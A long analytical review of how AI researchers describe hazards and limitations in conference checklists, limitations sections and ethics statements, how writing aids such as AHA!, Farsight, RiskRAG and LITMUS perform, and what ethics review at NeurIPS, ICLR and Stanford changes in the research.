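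A "yes" can be just as uninformative. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) is a mostly theoretical paper on models used to generate images. Its authors answered "yes" to whether they had discussed positive and negative impacts, pointed to an impact statement, and explained that they had no societal or ethical concern about the work. Another author could have given the same explanation for answering "not applicable".

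### Judging a reason by its length

Jinnath and Zhao examined 2,074 "no" answers that required a reason, across all the sub-questions in the EMNLP main track. Paper authors left the reason blank in 213 cases and wrote ten words or fewer in 721. Jinnath and Zhao count both groups, about 45% of the total, as failures.

The empty boxes are good evidence of carelessness, and the risk question had the highest share of them. Authors who answered "no" to whether they had given information about their use of AI assistants left the box empty only 3.1% of the time. That question is easier, since an author can answer it just by saying that they used a tool to correct grammar.

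The short reasons are much weaker evidence. Jinnath and Zhao's example of a proper explanation, from a question about licences, is "The artifacts are used with their original license." It has eight words, so it would fail their own test. They concede that a ten-word reason can be perfectly good and suggest that future researchers read the reasons. Until somebody does, the safe figure for bad reasons is the 10% that are blank. The true figure is somewhere between 10% and 45%, or higher if some of the long reasons are bad too.

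Some of them surely are. ICML's ready-made impact statement is 33 words long, so it would pass the test easily, but it would score zero on the eight fields. Jinnath and Zhao's recommendation of a minimum word count therefore looks like a mistake, because authors with nothing to say would pad their statements to reach it. Their better recommendations are that the form reject empty boxes and that reviewers look harder at the risk answers when the paper itself doesn't discuss risks.

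### Where a "yes" leads

The 47% who answered "yes" to the risk question are an upper limit on the share of papers that discuss risks. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors cited a limitations section that contains only technical details. They don't say how many did this, because they had no time to analyse the "yes" answers. They have published the data needed for that analysis, including the text of the cited sections for about nine tenths of the references.

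The researchers measured how often authors cited the same sections repeatedly by dividing the number of references in a checklist by the number of different sections cited. The median was 2.25. The ratio was above 4 in 132 checklists, and the most extreme one had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. A high ratio can be reasonable, since a single section on the experimental setup can properly answer three or four questions. But it leaves the reviewer to search a long section for one sentence that may not exist.

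Some authors clearly filled in the form in a hurry. In 281 main-track papers (15.5%), they answered "no" to a parent question and "yes" to a question that depended on it. For example, some said they had created no data or software, then said they had documented it. The abstract gives the share of contradictory checklists as 6%, but the detailed counts support the higher figure. None of these contradictions involved the risk question, because it has no parent question.

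Authors may also feel that a "yes" is the safer answer. Jinnath and Zhao cite a study by Magnusson, Smith and Dodge of 10,405 submissions that used an older reproducibility checklist. Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, and some authors gave the same answer to every question. The higher acceptance rate may just mean that careful researchers write better papers, but an author who hears about it has a reason to tick "yes" regardless.

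### What authors put in a compulsory section

The limitations sections are a better test of content than the checklist because authors had to write them in prose. Thaeprasit and colleagues used a language model to split 16,067 of these sections into short passages and label each passage from a list of types. When the model proposed new types, the researchers decided whether to add them. The final list had 40 types of limitation and ten types of other remark, such as plans for future work. On a sample of 150 papers, the researchers' labels agreed only moderately with one another (0.644 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the model's labels agreed with theirs to about the same degree.

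The average limitations section covered 1.63 types of limitation at ACL in 2020 and 3.02 at EMNLP in 2025. Since the length hardly changed, authors now write roughly 46 words on each type, down from about 87. That is still enough for a specific warning, like the invented one about fake product reviews.

The rule probably explains only part of this increase. The 2020 figure covers only the roughly 77 papers at the two conferences that had a limitations section that year. The average at ACL had already reached 2.47 in 2022, when the section was still voluntary.

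Much of the growth came from what Thaeprasit and colleagues call scope limitations, in which authors state what they left out, such as larger models or languages other than English. About 30% of sections included one in 2020, and over 65% did in 2025. Over the same period, authors wrote less about constraints built into their method, and scope limitations overtook these at almost exactly the time the rule arrived. The researchers warn against reading the rule as the cause, because large language models spread through the field in the same years, and few groups can afford to test the largest ones.

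Very little of this text is about harm. These are the most common limitation, the most common other remark and the types closest to a hazard or a harm:

| What the section mentions | Sections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Future work | 12,041 | 75% |
| Scope of the study | 10,091 | 63% |
| Bias and fairness | 453 | 2.8% |
| Misuse | 246 | 1.5% |
| Other societal and ethical risks | 228 | 1.4% |
| Privacy and security | 192 | 1.2% |
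| Toxic output | 128 | 0.8% |
| Environmental impact | 106 | 0.7% |

Together, the last six cover at most 8% of the papers. The rule required authors to discuss limitations, which are not the same as hazards, so they aren't at fault. Some ACL authors also write a separate ethics statement, where they may have put the rest. Still, the limitations section is usually a poor place to look for risks, though some of the EMNLP authors who answered "yes" sent readers there.

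Authors mentioned misuse at about the same rate in papers written entirely at large companies (1.4%) and in papers with no large company involved (1.6%).

Papers also report similar limitations across research areas. Thaeprasit and colleagues used 6,742 papers to compare how often all 40 types of limitation appeared in 29 areas. Only 32 of the 1,160 combinations of area and type differed significantly from the average for the field. One exception was human-centred language research, where authors mentioned societal and ethical risks nearly six times as often as expected.

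The uniformity is probably somewhat exaggerated for the rare types. An average area has about 230 papers, and at the overall rate three or four of them would mention misuse. An area's rate would have to be very different for a test that corrects for 1,160 comparisons to detect it. For common types like scope the result is more convincing, but also less worrying, since researchers in different areas often use the same models and face the same shortage of computing power. Hazards ought to vary more, because a translation system in a hospital and a program that summarises news can have identical limitations but hurt different people when they make mistakes.

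### Softening the admission

Authors often follow a limitation with a plan to fix it, which Thaeprasit and colleagues call a "soft landing". When a limitation was followed by a different kind of remark, that remark was about future work 40% of the time. They calculated that the figure would be 33% if the passages in each section were in random order. The pattern is therefore real but modest, and it owes more to the amount of future work in these sections than to where authors place it.

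The effect is stronger in the opposite order. When authors admitted that their method did worse than a rival or made little improvement, they had just mentioned a strong result 23% of the time, compared with 9% in random order.

The program found no explicit limitation in 90 papers from 2025. When the researchers read these papers, they found sections that hinted at a limitation only by mentioning a plan, such as extending the method to further cases. Readers have to infer the gap from the plan. Leaving a hazard unstated in this way would be more serious. If the shop's engineers wrote that "future versions could use a restricted password", few customers would realize that the present version can delete their orders.

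The few authors who mentioned toxic output did rather better. Of the 57 times they went from that risk to another kind of remark, 11 were to a remedy they had already tried and only four were to future work. After privacy and security risks, they described an attempted remedy in 16 of 80 cases, about two and a half times as often as expected if the remarks came in random order. The numbers are small and some of the remedies failed, but the pattern suggests that authors who think of a particular hazard are more likely to have done something about it. Mentions of safeguards already in place were much rarer in the 2021 NeurIPS impact statements.

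### When the rule supplies the words

Authors at the music conferences follow the wording of a rule closely. NIME's guidelines request information on funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare, plus anything else that helps to "ethically situate your research". Most authors wrote only one paragraph on those points. Barnett and colleagues regard this as formulaic, and it is, but the guidelines don't mention harm from the finished instrument or software. NIME authors often chose to discuss ethical questions elsewhere in the paper.

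At ISMIR, where ethics statements were optional, 29 of the 37 statements discussed the ethical implications of the work. Six of the other eight reported only that an ethics board had approved the study, which concerns research ethics rather than impact. Among the 29, copyright infringement came up 13 times, lost jobs eight times and the effect on the climate three times. Barnett and colleagues conclude that most ethics statements in AI music research fail to serve their purpose, but this fits NIME much better than ISMIR, where by their own count nearly four in five statements did serve it.

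They also surveyed 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had some form of ethics statement, and only two of those discussed copyright infringement. VampNet, which had no statement, was trained on hundreds of thousands of songs that its makers had scraped. Moûsai used about 50,000 songs from Spotify and defended this as legal in its ethics statement.

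Barnett and colleagues want audio conferences to require a separate page on ethics, show authors good examples, and perhaps collect the page a week before the paper so that it isn't an afterthought. The examples are the most promising part, but authors may copy them.

Some authors copy statements even when nobody provides a model text. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) covers statements on how authors used AI tools, which are not hazard statements but come from a similar duty. An identical statement appeared in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026. It had all the details such a statement should have, so anyone who read only one of the papers would have thought it good. The copies made up less than 1% of the 12,577 ICLR statements studied, though the count would have missed any with a few words changed. The format mattered less than one might expect, as disclosures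 were mostly short at ICLR, where authors wrote free text, and especially at EMNLP, where they filled in the checklist.

Of the four main conferences, only ICML gives authors an official text to copy for their impact statement. Neither of the text's two sentences describes a particular consequence. For authors who want to write their own, ICML links to tips written in 2020 for the old NeurIPS rule.

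Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ICML papers use the ready-made text, though it would be easy to make because the wording is fixed and the papers are public. A high total would not prove much by itself, since many ICML papers are theoretical and the text suits them well enough. It would be more useful to know how often the text appears in papers about systems that act on people's money, health or files.

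ICML's ethics guidelines require more than the two sentences of ready-made text provide. Authors are supposed to identify direct risks and include "a thoughtful discussion" of them, with reasons for their decisions and preferably some way to reduce the risks. When a published paper contains only the ready-made text, readers can't tell whether its authors did all this and found nothing to report or just pasted the text in at the last minute.

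## Why authors stay general, and which writing aids help

Authors who describe hazards vaguely may have run out of time, may not know what could go wrong, or may know and prefer not to say. Vagueness is more excusable when a paper presents a general method with no specific application. Most of the evidence on these causes comes from small surveys and interviews in which researchers explain their own behaviour.

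### Two hours at the end of a project

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers about the 2020 NeurIPS rule on impact statements. About three quarters had submitted a paper that year. Most of these submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. Nearly half said the task wasn't challenging, and one respondent compared it to writing fiction.

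More than three quarters of the submitters surveyed believed that NeurIPS ignored the statements. They were nearly right, since the conference had said it would not reject a paper solely because of a poor statement. The sample is unusual, though, because most of the respondents who spent less than an hour on the statement had their paper accepted, while NeurIPS accepted only about a fifth of all submissions.

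Two hours isn't long enough to run trials, so lack of time can explain why authors leave out likelihood and checks. The low stakes better explain why they also leave out the people affected, which lack of time can't account for.

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project. None did so unless a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it. Ten said they spent too little time on the question and four said they spent none. They blamed the pressure to publish quickly and the lack of an established method for anticipating consequences.

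Eighteen of the same interviewees had seen their own work have unintended effects, and 13 of those described how this changed their later decisions. Three of them dropped a project or an idea. So indifference doesn't seem to be the main problem, at least among people willing to be interviewed on the subject.

### Not knowing what could go wrong

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) suggest that researchers overlook harms because of a "failure of imagination", the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's phrase for forecasts that miss what the future turns out to contain. They read the impact statements in 35 early versions of NeurIPS 2020 papers. Some authors treated "harm" as a matter of war or mass disaster and ignored harm to individuals. Others assumed that a defence against attacks on AI systems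 must be good for everyone. In one paper, the authors wrote that a failure of their method would confuse researchers or engineers but have no negative consequences for society.

Boyarskaya and colleagues don't say how common each pattern was, and they offer their explanation as a conjecture. An author who had thought of a harm and decided not to mention it could have written the same sentences.

The interviews are better evidence that foresight is hard. One language researcher told Do and colleagues about a prototype that the researcher's team had put online, expecting few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it and answering critics.

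Many of the researchers also assumed somebody else was looking for problems. Students relied on their advisers, and several professors thought students had learned to spot problems in ethics courses. Some researchers relied on their university's ethics board, although American rules bar these boards from considering effects on society at large.

Training may help. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten Google employees who built applications by writing prompts for a language model. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harm while doing so, but none of the other six did. People who care about harm are more likely to acquire this expertise, so the difference may be due as much to interest as to knowledge.

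### Reasons to keep quiet

Prunkl and colleagues argue that researchers have an incentive to write about minor risks, or about risks that don't threaten their own interests or their employer's. Companies also have to worry about legal liability. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure it. The nanoscience researchers whose risk registers focused on laboratory safety seem to fit it, but in interviews they said it was because they had no guidance on how to assess larger impacts and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

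The limitations sections of ACL and EMNLP papers don't support the argument either, since authors at large companies mentioned misuse about as often as everyone else. But both groups mentioned it so rarely that they may have had the same reasons for leaving it out.

Interviews provide more direct evidence of fear. Over half of the researchers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed raised the worry that disclosing limitations would get a paper rejected. One disclosed only a few to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Two said their advisers had told them they were listing too many. Another researcher knew that some of a paper's limitations could have negative effects on society but chose to leave them out because other machine learning papers don't mention such things.

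Fear of rejection would also explain why authors prefer to describe risks that other papers share. A sentence about deepfakes doesn't hurt a paper's chances, because every rival paper on image generation could include it. But if the shop's engineers published a paper on their coding agent and reported that it deleted orders in 6 of 200 runs, a reviewer could count that result against them, while rivals who never ran the trials would have no failure rate to report.

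### Methods with no particular use

Somebody who invents a faster way to train neural networks can't know whether a hospital, a bank or an army will use it. Prunkl and colleagues accept that foreseeing the uses of basic AI research is very hard, even for social scientists who specialise in this. A list of everything people do with neural networks would be long and useless, so researchers who publish general methods are right not to write one. The NeurIPS guidance excuses them from doing so for much the same reason.

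Boyarskaya and colleagues object to the weaker version of the argument, that a general method is neutral. They say developers often have an application in mind, which affects where the method works well. Their example is programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative, which developers first built to assess product reviews and others later used to predict suicidal intent. The original developers could hardly have foreseen this use, but they could have told later users what kind of text the programs were trained on and how they failed on other kinds.

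A paper on a general method can still fill several of the eight fields, because some hazards come from the method itself. Suppose a team invents a way to shrink image classifiers and writes: "Our method removes connections that the network seldom uses. On categories with under 50 training images, errors rose from 29% to 48%, although the overall error rate barely changed. Users should test rare categories separately." This statement gives a source, a trigger, a likelihood and a safeguard. The effect, the people affected and the severity depend on whether the rare category is a kind of orchid or tumour, so the team can reasonably leave those fields to whoever builds the application.

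But a purely theoretical paper, such as a proof that an algorithm eventually finds the best answer, may have no failure to report, in which case "not applicable" is an honest answer.

### Questions and examples

When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most with the broader impact statement, 92% of respondents said examples. NeurIPS offered little official guidance in 2020. An unofficial guide provided guiding questions and several sample statements, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*.

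One respondent to the survey, however, predicted that the statements would become a formality because authors could look at previous years' papers for "inspiration". Prunkl and colleagues likewise warn that overly prescriptive guidance could lead to boilerplate, while too little guidance could lead to poor statements.

Guiding questions carry less of this risk, since authors have to supply the answers. REAL ML, a tool that Smith and colleagues developed, takes researchers through a worksheet on a particular paper and ends with a draft of the limitations section. The developers tried two orders. When participants started with a list of common types of limitation, they stuck too closely to its examples. They had more ideas of their own when they first reviewed the decisions and constraints that had shaped their project. A form for hazards would probably also work better with questions about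 the system before any list of typical hazards.

Four researchers used the nearly finished tool on papers they were about to submit, and all four agreed that it had better prepared them to write about limitations. The test was very small, and it measured how well prepared the researchers felt, not what they wrote. Support for longer forms is similarly tentative. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams completed one of three existing impact-assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot. The study concludes that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms.

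### Programs that suggest harms

Other aids generate some of the possible harms for the author. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts from a short description of a planned system, such as one that screens job applicants, and a list of possible errors, such as rejecting a qualified person. The language model GPT-3 suggests who could be affected, including indirectly, such as the applicant's family. For every combination of group and error, the program writes a short scene that stops before the consequence. Crowd workers and GPT-3 then complete the scenes.

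The researchers collected 4,113 harms for five systems that made yes-or-no decisions. GPT-3 and the 98 crowd workers produced similar numbers of distinct harms but different kinds, so together they covered more than either alone. Nine responsible AI professionals reviewed the results and found harms they believed they would have missed.

They also noted that users of the tool have to review ideas instead of coming up with them. The experiments produced over 800 suggested harms per system. Reading them at ten seconds each would take more than two hours, longer than most of the NeurIPS authors in the survey spent on the whole statement, though a real user could ask for fewer. GPT-3 is also very old now, and a newer model would probably write better suggestions, but somebody would still have to decide which ones apply.

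For any such tool, it matters whether the scene specifies what an organisation will do with the system's decision. Buçinca and colleagues sometimes left this open in pilot experiments, and both the crowd and GPT-3 then described bad uses of the system instead of harm to the person in the scene. The researchers solved this by adding facts, for example that a program for detecting toxic language in an email will notify the employee's manager.

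Farsight works inside the software in which people write prompts. For each prompt, it shows news articles about similar cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. A language model also suggests uses, the people involved and possible harms, which the user can edit. Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 people who build applications by writing prompts. Afterwards, the participants were better at identifying a prompt's potential harms on their own. This is more encouraging than a long list of harms from the tool would be, because it suggests that the participants had learned something.

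### Copied risks in model cards

A model card is a document in which developers describe an AI model's intended uses, test results and risks. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the 450,000 model cards that were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in July 2024. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had copied the text word for word from a set of 2,672 cards, so about six cards in a thousand had a risk section of their own.

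Copying an earlier description of hazards is sometimes reasonable. Many developers retrain an existing model slightly, and the new model inherits most of the old one's hazards. But the copied text can't cover what the retraining changed.

RiskRAG is a program that drafts risk sections for model cards. It searches the 2,672 original cards and 649 incident reports for risks that suit a given model, and a language model organizes them by use and lists ways to reduce each one. When 50 developers had to make the case for using a model in hiring, 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card. In another study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for a media industry task. With the RiskRAG reports, they gave better reasons and decided more cautiously.

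Rao and colleagues were right to test readers, since disclosures are meant for them. But their result doesn't show that the risks in the reports were real, because a detailed but false warning could also make people more cautious.

### Checking suggestions against published evidence

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) addresses accuracy more directly. The user describes an AI application in a few sentences. The program takes a risk category, such as environmental harm, from a list of 24 and forms the claim that this is a risk in the application. It splits the claim into smaller ones, searches the web for evidence on each and estimates whether the evidence supports it. If more than half of these have support, the program counts the risk as relevant and puts it on a "risk card" with the sources.

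For the test, the researchers rewrote 200 real incidents as neutral descriptions that left out what went wrong, and added 120 invented pairs of an application and an unrelated risk. LITMUS classified 88% of the 320 cases correctly, compared with 89% for GPT-OSS-120B, a language model working without the search. Both wrongly reported a risk in more than a quarter of the invented pairs.

The search helped in other ways. When the researchers reworded the claims to say that something was *not* a risk, LITMUS still got 89% right, while the plain model dropped to 83% because it tended to label too many things as risks. The plain model also invented references. Of 75 checked, only 14 had the right author, year, venue and link.

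The test was probably easier than real foresight, because many of the incidents are well known and a web search can turn up articles they prompted. Even so, LITMUS missed one of the most famous incidents, in which the property company Zillow shut down its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions. LITMUS found research on predicting house prices accurately and ruled out poor performance as a risk.

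Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the program treats a hazard as unsupported if nobody has published anything about it. Yet a harm that has never happened may be the most important one to mention. They found this limit with risks from interactions among several AI systems, which have been written about less than discrimination.

The evaluations of these tools measured different things:

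| Aid | More hazards? | More specific hazards? | More accurate hazards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL ML | Not counted; four users felt better prepared | Not measured | Not measured |
| AHA! | Yes, for crowd and model together compared with either alone | Names a group and an error by design; no comparison with unaided authors | Judged only for sense and relevance |
| Farsight | Users identified harms better on their own afterwards | Users reported thinking more about the people affected | No test against real failures |
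| RiskRAG | Developers rated its reports above ordinary cards | Yes, in developers' ratings | Compared with good human-written cards, not with real failures |
| LITMUS | Not measured; chooses from 24 categories | No | 88% of categories correct, about the same as a plain model |

Accuracy is the hardest column to fill because a predicted harm may never occur. Experts also differ on what counts as a risk. Tirupathi and colleagues cite the Farsight study and other studies as evidence of low agreement among people who rate anticipated harms.

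### Specific in form, generic in substance

Language models readily write specific-sounding sentences when asked. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes a prompt that tells GPT-4.1 to give concrete details of how a risk arises. The prompt gives "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as its good example and "Creates bias in the system" as its bad one.

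The good example is much better, and it earns points for stating the effect and who is affected. But it is specific only to a type of product. A model could write the same sentence about any program that sorts job applications, including one whose makers had found and fixed this fault.

Rao and colleagues make a related criticism of AHA! and Farsight. Both tools work from a description of how a system will be used, so they would list the same risks for two image generators even if only one was trained on pornographic images.

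LITMUS shows that adding sources doesn't solve the problem. One of its sample cards is for a system that analyses data to improve vehicle fleet operations and driver safety. The card lists exposure to toxic content as a risk because AI training data from public websites probably contains some. That would be true of nearly any large language model, and the card doesn't describe what a driver might see. It also gives a probability of 0.98, which concerns how well the evidence supports the claim. Readers could easily mistake this for the chance of harm, but LITMUS doesn't estimate the likelihood or severity of harms. The card gets one point on the eight fields, for the source.

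Evaluations can miss this weakness if they judge only the writing. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* assesses model-written harms for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. A well-written account of something the system can't do might pass all four. A stricter test would compare the suggested hazards with failures testers find in the same system, which none of the evaluations in the table did.

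Authors can get better answers from a language model by giving it facts about their own system. If the shop's engineers asked one about "a coding agent that tidies a test database", the answer might well include the risk that the agent could delete customers' records, which would be a good guess. But the agent's password also opens the live database, and the model would have that fact only if the engineers had checked the password and included what they found in the prompt.

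## What ethics review changes in the research

If a paper's hazard statement is vague, a reviewer may flag the paper, and an ethics reviewer may then suggest changes. A good suggestion could improve the research as well as the statement, but the project is usually finished by then.

### From the flag to the decision

Reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or about 3%. Only eight of those were flagged by more than one reviewer, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* by Bengio, Raji and colleagues. As an experiment, the conference also had two separate committees review each of 882 papers. The first committee flagged 23 and the second flagged 22, but they agreed on only three, so a paper flagged by one committee had about a one in seven chance of being flagged by the other.

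In 2022, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers for ethics review but ticked no category of concern for 115 of them (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, 2022). The chairs went through all 115 by hand and saw no apparent ethical issue in 103. The next year, NeurIPS made reviewers choose at least one category. ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), has an optional box for the reviewer's reasons.

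Reviewers also failed to flag papers that needed ethics review. The NeurIPS chairs found some of these by searching for topics such as surveillance and facial recognition. That works for hazards with familiar names, but it would probably miss a paper on a coding agent whose password gives it access to the wrong database.

In 2021, most flagged papers went to two ethics reviewers, who often disagreed. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that both reviewers saw an issue in 39% of these papers, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed about the other 26%.

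Ethics reviewers still only advise the ordinary reviewers and chairs, who make the decisions at NeurIPS (2026). In 2021 the chairs conditionally accepted eight papers, requiring certain changes, and later accepted all eight. They rejected one other paper because the changes could not realistically have been made before the final deadline. Liu and colleagues point out that a conditional acceptance is the only outcome in which anyone checks the changes before publication. In other cases, authors can promise a revision without making it.

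Other conferences have used conditions just as sparingly. ICLR imposed them on five papers in 2023, after its chairs reviewed 190 flagged papers. The 2021 conference of the North American Chapter of the ACL (NAACL) accepted seven papers conditionally. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, most of the conditions involved clarifying how the authors had handled research on human subjects. But the ethics chairs noted that if researchers violated people's privacy when collecting data, nothing they write in the paper can remedy it.

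### What ethics reviewers ask for

Liu and colleagues, who also coded 231 impact statements from NeurIPS 2021, read all 96 public ethics reviews from that year, which covered 50 papers. One review could fall into several of these categories:

| What the ethics review contains | Reviews, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| An issue that takes ethical judgement, such as bias or surveillance | 67 |
| A policy issue, such as missing details of an ethics board's approval | 21 |
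| Advice to add material | 64 |
| Advice to remove material | 6 |
| Advice to identify or discuss a problem | 49 |
| Advice on reducing harm | 26 |

Two thirds of the reviews advised authors to add something. Reviewers asked authors to discuss a problem nearly twice as often as they asked for a way to reduce it. One reviewer told the authors that they did not have to "fix" two concerns but should be able to discuss them. Another suggested adding a paragraph on broader impacts to the conclusion, "without substantive changes to the rest of the paper".

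The material added after ethics review is sometimes substantive. One reviewer asked how well a method worked on different kinds of faces, which the authors could hardly answer without new analysis. The few requests to remove something were mostly more demanding. One group had used 80 Million Tiny Images, a data set that its makers had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and the ethics reviewer recommended dropping it. The group explained that it had used the data set "simply because" an earlier ICLR paper had, and agreed to substitute another.

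In the public ethics reviews, authors who replied always accepted at least some of the suggestions. These reviews are a skewed sample because they cover every accepted paper that had an ethics review, but only the few rejected papers whose authors agreed to publish their reviews. The reviews of another 215 rejected papers, about four fifths of all flagged papers, are not public.

The reply rates give a rough idea of the skew. Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews, or 58%. Bengio and colleagues counted 140 replies to all 452 ethics reviews, so if the two counts are comparable, authors replied to only about a quarter of the private ones. By the time the ethics reviews arrived, authors had already seen their scores, and those who expected a rejection had little reason to argue about ethics.

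### What authors change before they resubmit

Researchers usually submit a rejected paper elsewhere, where new reviewers may not know it was flagged. To follow such papers, Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, with 185,194 public reviews, and found 2,498 flagged submissions. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a database of scholarly works for later versions of those papers, using titles, authors' names and key terms, and found 601 likely matches. After reading each pair of papers, they kept 446.

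For each pair, the coders found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. Suppose the shop's engineers had submitted a paper on their coding agent, and a reviewer had flagged its access to the live database. If the engineers added nothing about this in the next version, the coders would record no observable change. Adding a paragraph to warn readers about the password would be a mainly rhetorical change. Releasing the agent only to testers who agree to restrict its password would be a change of procedure, a category that also includes consent and oversight. Repeating the 200 trials with a restricted password would be a change of method, as would using different data or a different model.

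| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1% |

In 76 cases (17%), the authors changed their work as well as the text of their papers. Some added safety evaluations or removed information that identified people, and others obtained an ethics board's review or restricted access to their data. Nishi and colleagues call this low share concerning.

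Not every flag deserved a response, so the low rate of research changes is less damning than it looks. If a third of ICLR's flags were mistaken, as the NeurIPS ethics reviewers' verdicts suggest for 2021, only about 300 of the 446 papers had a problem to fix, and up to a quarter of their authors changed the research. Some rhetorical changes may also have been what the reviewer wanted. Nishi and colleagues correctly count a new discussion of harm as no change to the research, but ethics reviewers at NeurIPS requested that kind of change most often.

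Many of these authors may never have heard from an ethics reviewer. In 2023, ICLR gave priority in ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and most papers with lower scores were going to be rejected. If other years were similar, the 17% mostly reflects what authors do after an ordinary reviewer flags their paper for ethics review, and expert advice might have achieved more.

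Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they missed projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. They found no later version of 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. Most of these probably disappeared for other reasons, and some of the 2026 papers may not have reappeared yet. But if authors abandoned one in ten of them because of a flag, that would be 141 projects, nearly twice the number in which Nishi and colleagues saw a change of method or procedure.

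The lack of a comparison group could bias the result in the opposite direction. Researchers also add evaluations and replace data sets when they resubmit unflagged papers, often because a technical reviewer complained or a better data set came out. Without knowing how often this happens, one can't tell how many of the 76 changes the flag caused. The same coders could read a few hundred unflagged resubmissions on similar topics and count the new safety evaluations.

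Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 cases to learn more about the authors' reasons. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. At least once, that reviewer gave the paper a higher score than the others did, so the concern was probably not why it was rejected.

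The researchers invited authors from all 25 cases to an interview, and three accepted. One described revisions that were mostly extra tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods essentially unchanged, and likened peer review to a "coin flip". The third had cut a part of the paper that reviewers disliked and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling, yet described peer review as an "editorial process". Three volunteers can't represent everyone who wrote the 446 papers, but their accounts illustrate how weakly the changes in a paper can reflect its author's opinion of the criticism.

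Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can reconsider the concern. The NeurIPS experiment supports this, since a second committee will usually not repeat the first one's flag. Authors would also have to disclose mistaken flags, so the new reviewer should be able to dismiss them.

### Asking before the money arrives

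Stanford University moved the ethics questions to the start of the project. Its Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, applies to researchers who seek grants from participating programmes. The first of these was a large AI institute at the university, which doesn't release the money until the researchers have completed the review.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the form, which usually takes about a page. Researchers first describe risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to other parts of the world. They then state a principle for reducing each risk and turn it into specific design decisions. This second part was added after early applicants named a risk and then argued it was unlikely. A form that includes likelihood, as the eight fields do, could invite the same evasion if it doesn't also require evidence.

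At least two professors from different fields read and comment on each statement. The panel can ask the researchers to respond, and as a last resort it can recommend against funding. It reviewed 41 proposals in its first year and asked for a response on 16 of them, including all six large ones. It eventually supported every proposal.

Researchers on one large project planned an AI tutoring system. The panel asked whether schools might use it to replace teachers, and whether a system that learns to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the system for use with a teacher in the room, testing it with diverse groups of students, and working with experts on educational equity. Another team wanted to detect stress in office workers and at first promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel asked for specific features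 at this early stage, the team explained how it would protect the data and promised to describe the privacy measures in all its papers.

The panel looked for hazards that the researchers had missed. It raised at least one new issue in 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, but panelists suggested remedies only six times.

Researchers from 23 of those 35 projects answered a survey, and in 58% of the responses they said the review had influenced the project's design. Because there were so few responses, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* web page. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects that did not respond, the share across all 35 would be around 38%.

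The 58% is not comparable to the 17% from ICLR, because Nishi and colleagues compared two versions of a paper, while the Stanford researchers reported on themselves. "Influenced" can mean anything from a new research question to a passing thought, and people who have just received a grant may judge the process that came with it favorably. Bernstein and colleagues also had no record of what the researchers would have done without the ethics review, and a few of them had applied partly because of it.

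In interviews with 16 of the grantees, only four could name a concrete change to their research, and one of those four was considering making privacy the main question of the project. Six expected the review to affect later work, and five reported no change. The remaining grantee said the review might have made a difference, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

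The argument for early review is strong even though the measured effects are weak. A team can restrict the password with almost no extra work before it builds its agent, but once the paper is finished, the team has to rerun its trials. But early review is harder to provide on a large scale. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports just over 160 proposals reviewed since 2020, while NeurIPS received 13,321 submissions in 2023 alone.

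### Who uses the published statements

A hazard statement could be useful even if its authors changed nothing in their research, as long as someone who builds on the work reads it and takes precautions. The studies of NeurIPS and ICLR papers track what authors do, so they don't measure whether readers take precautions.

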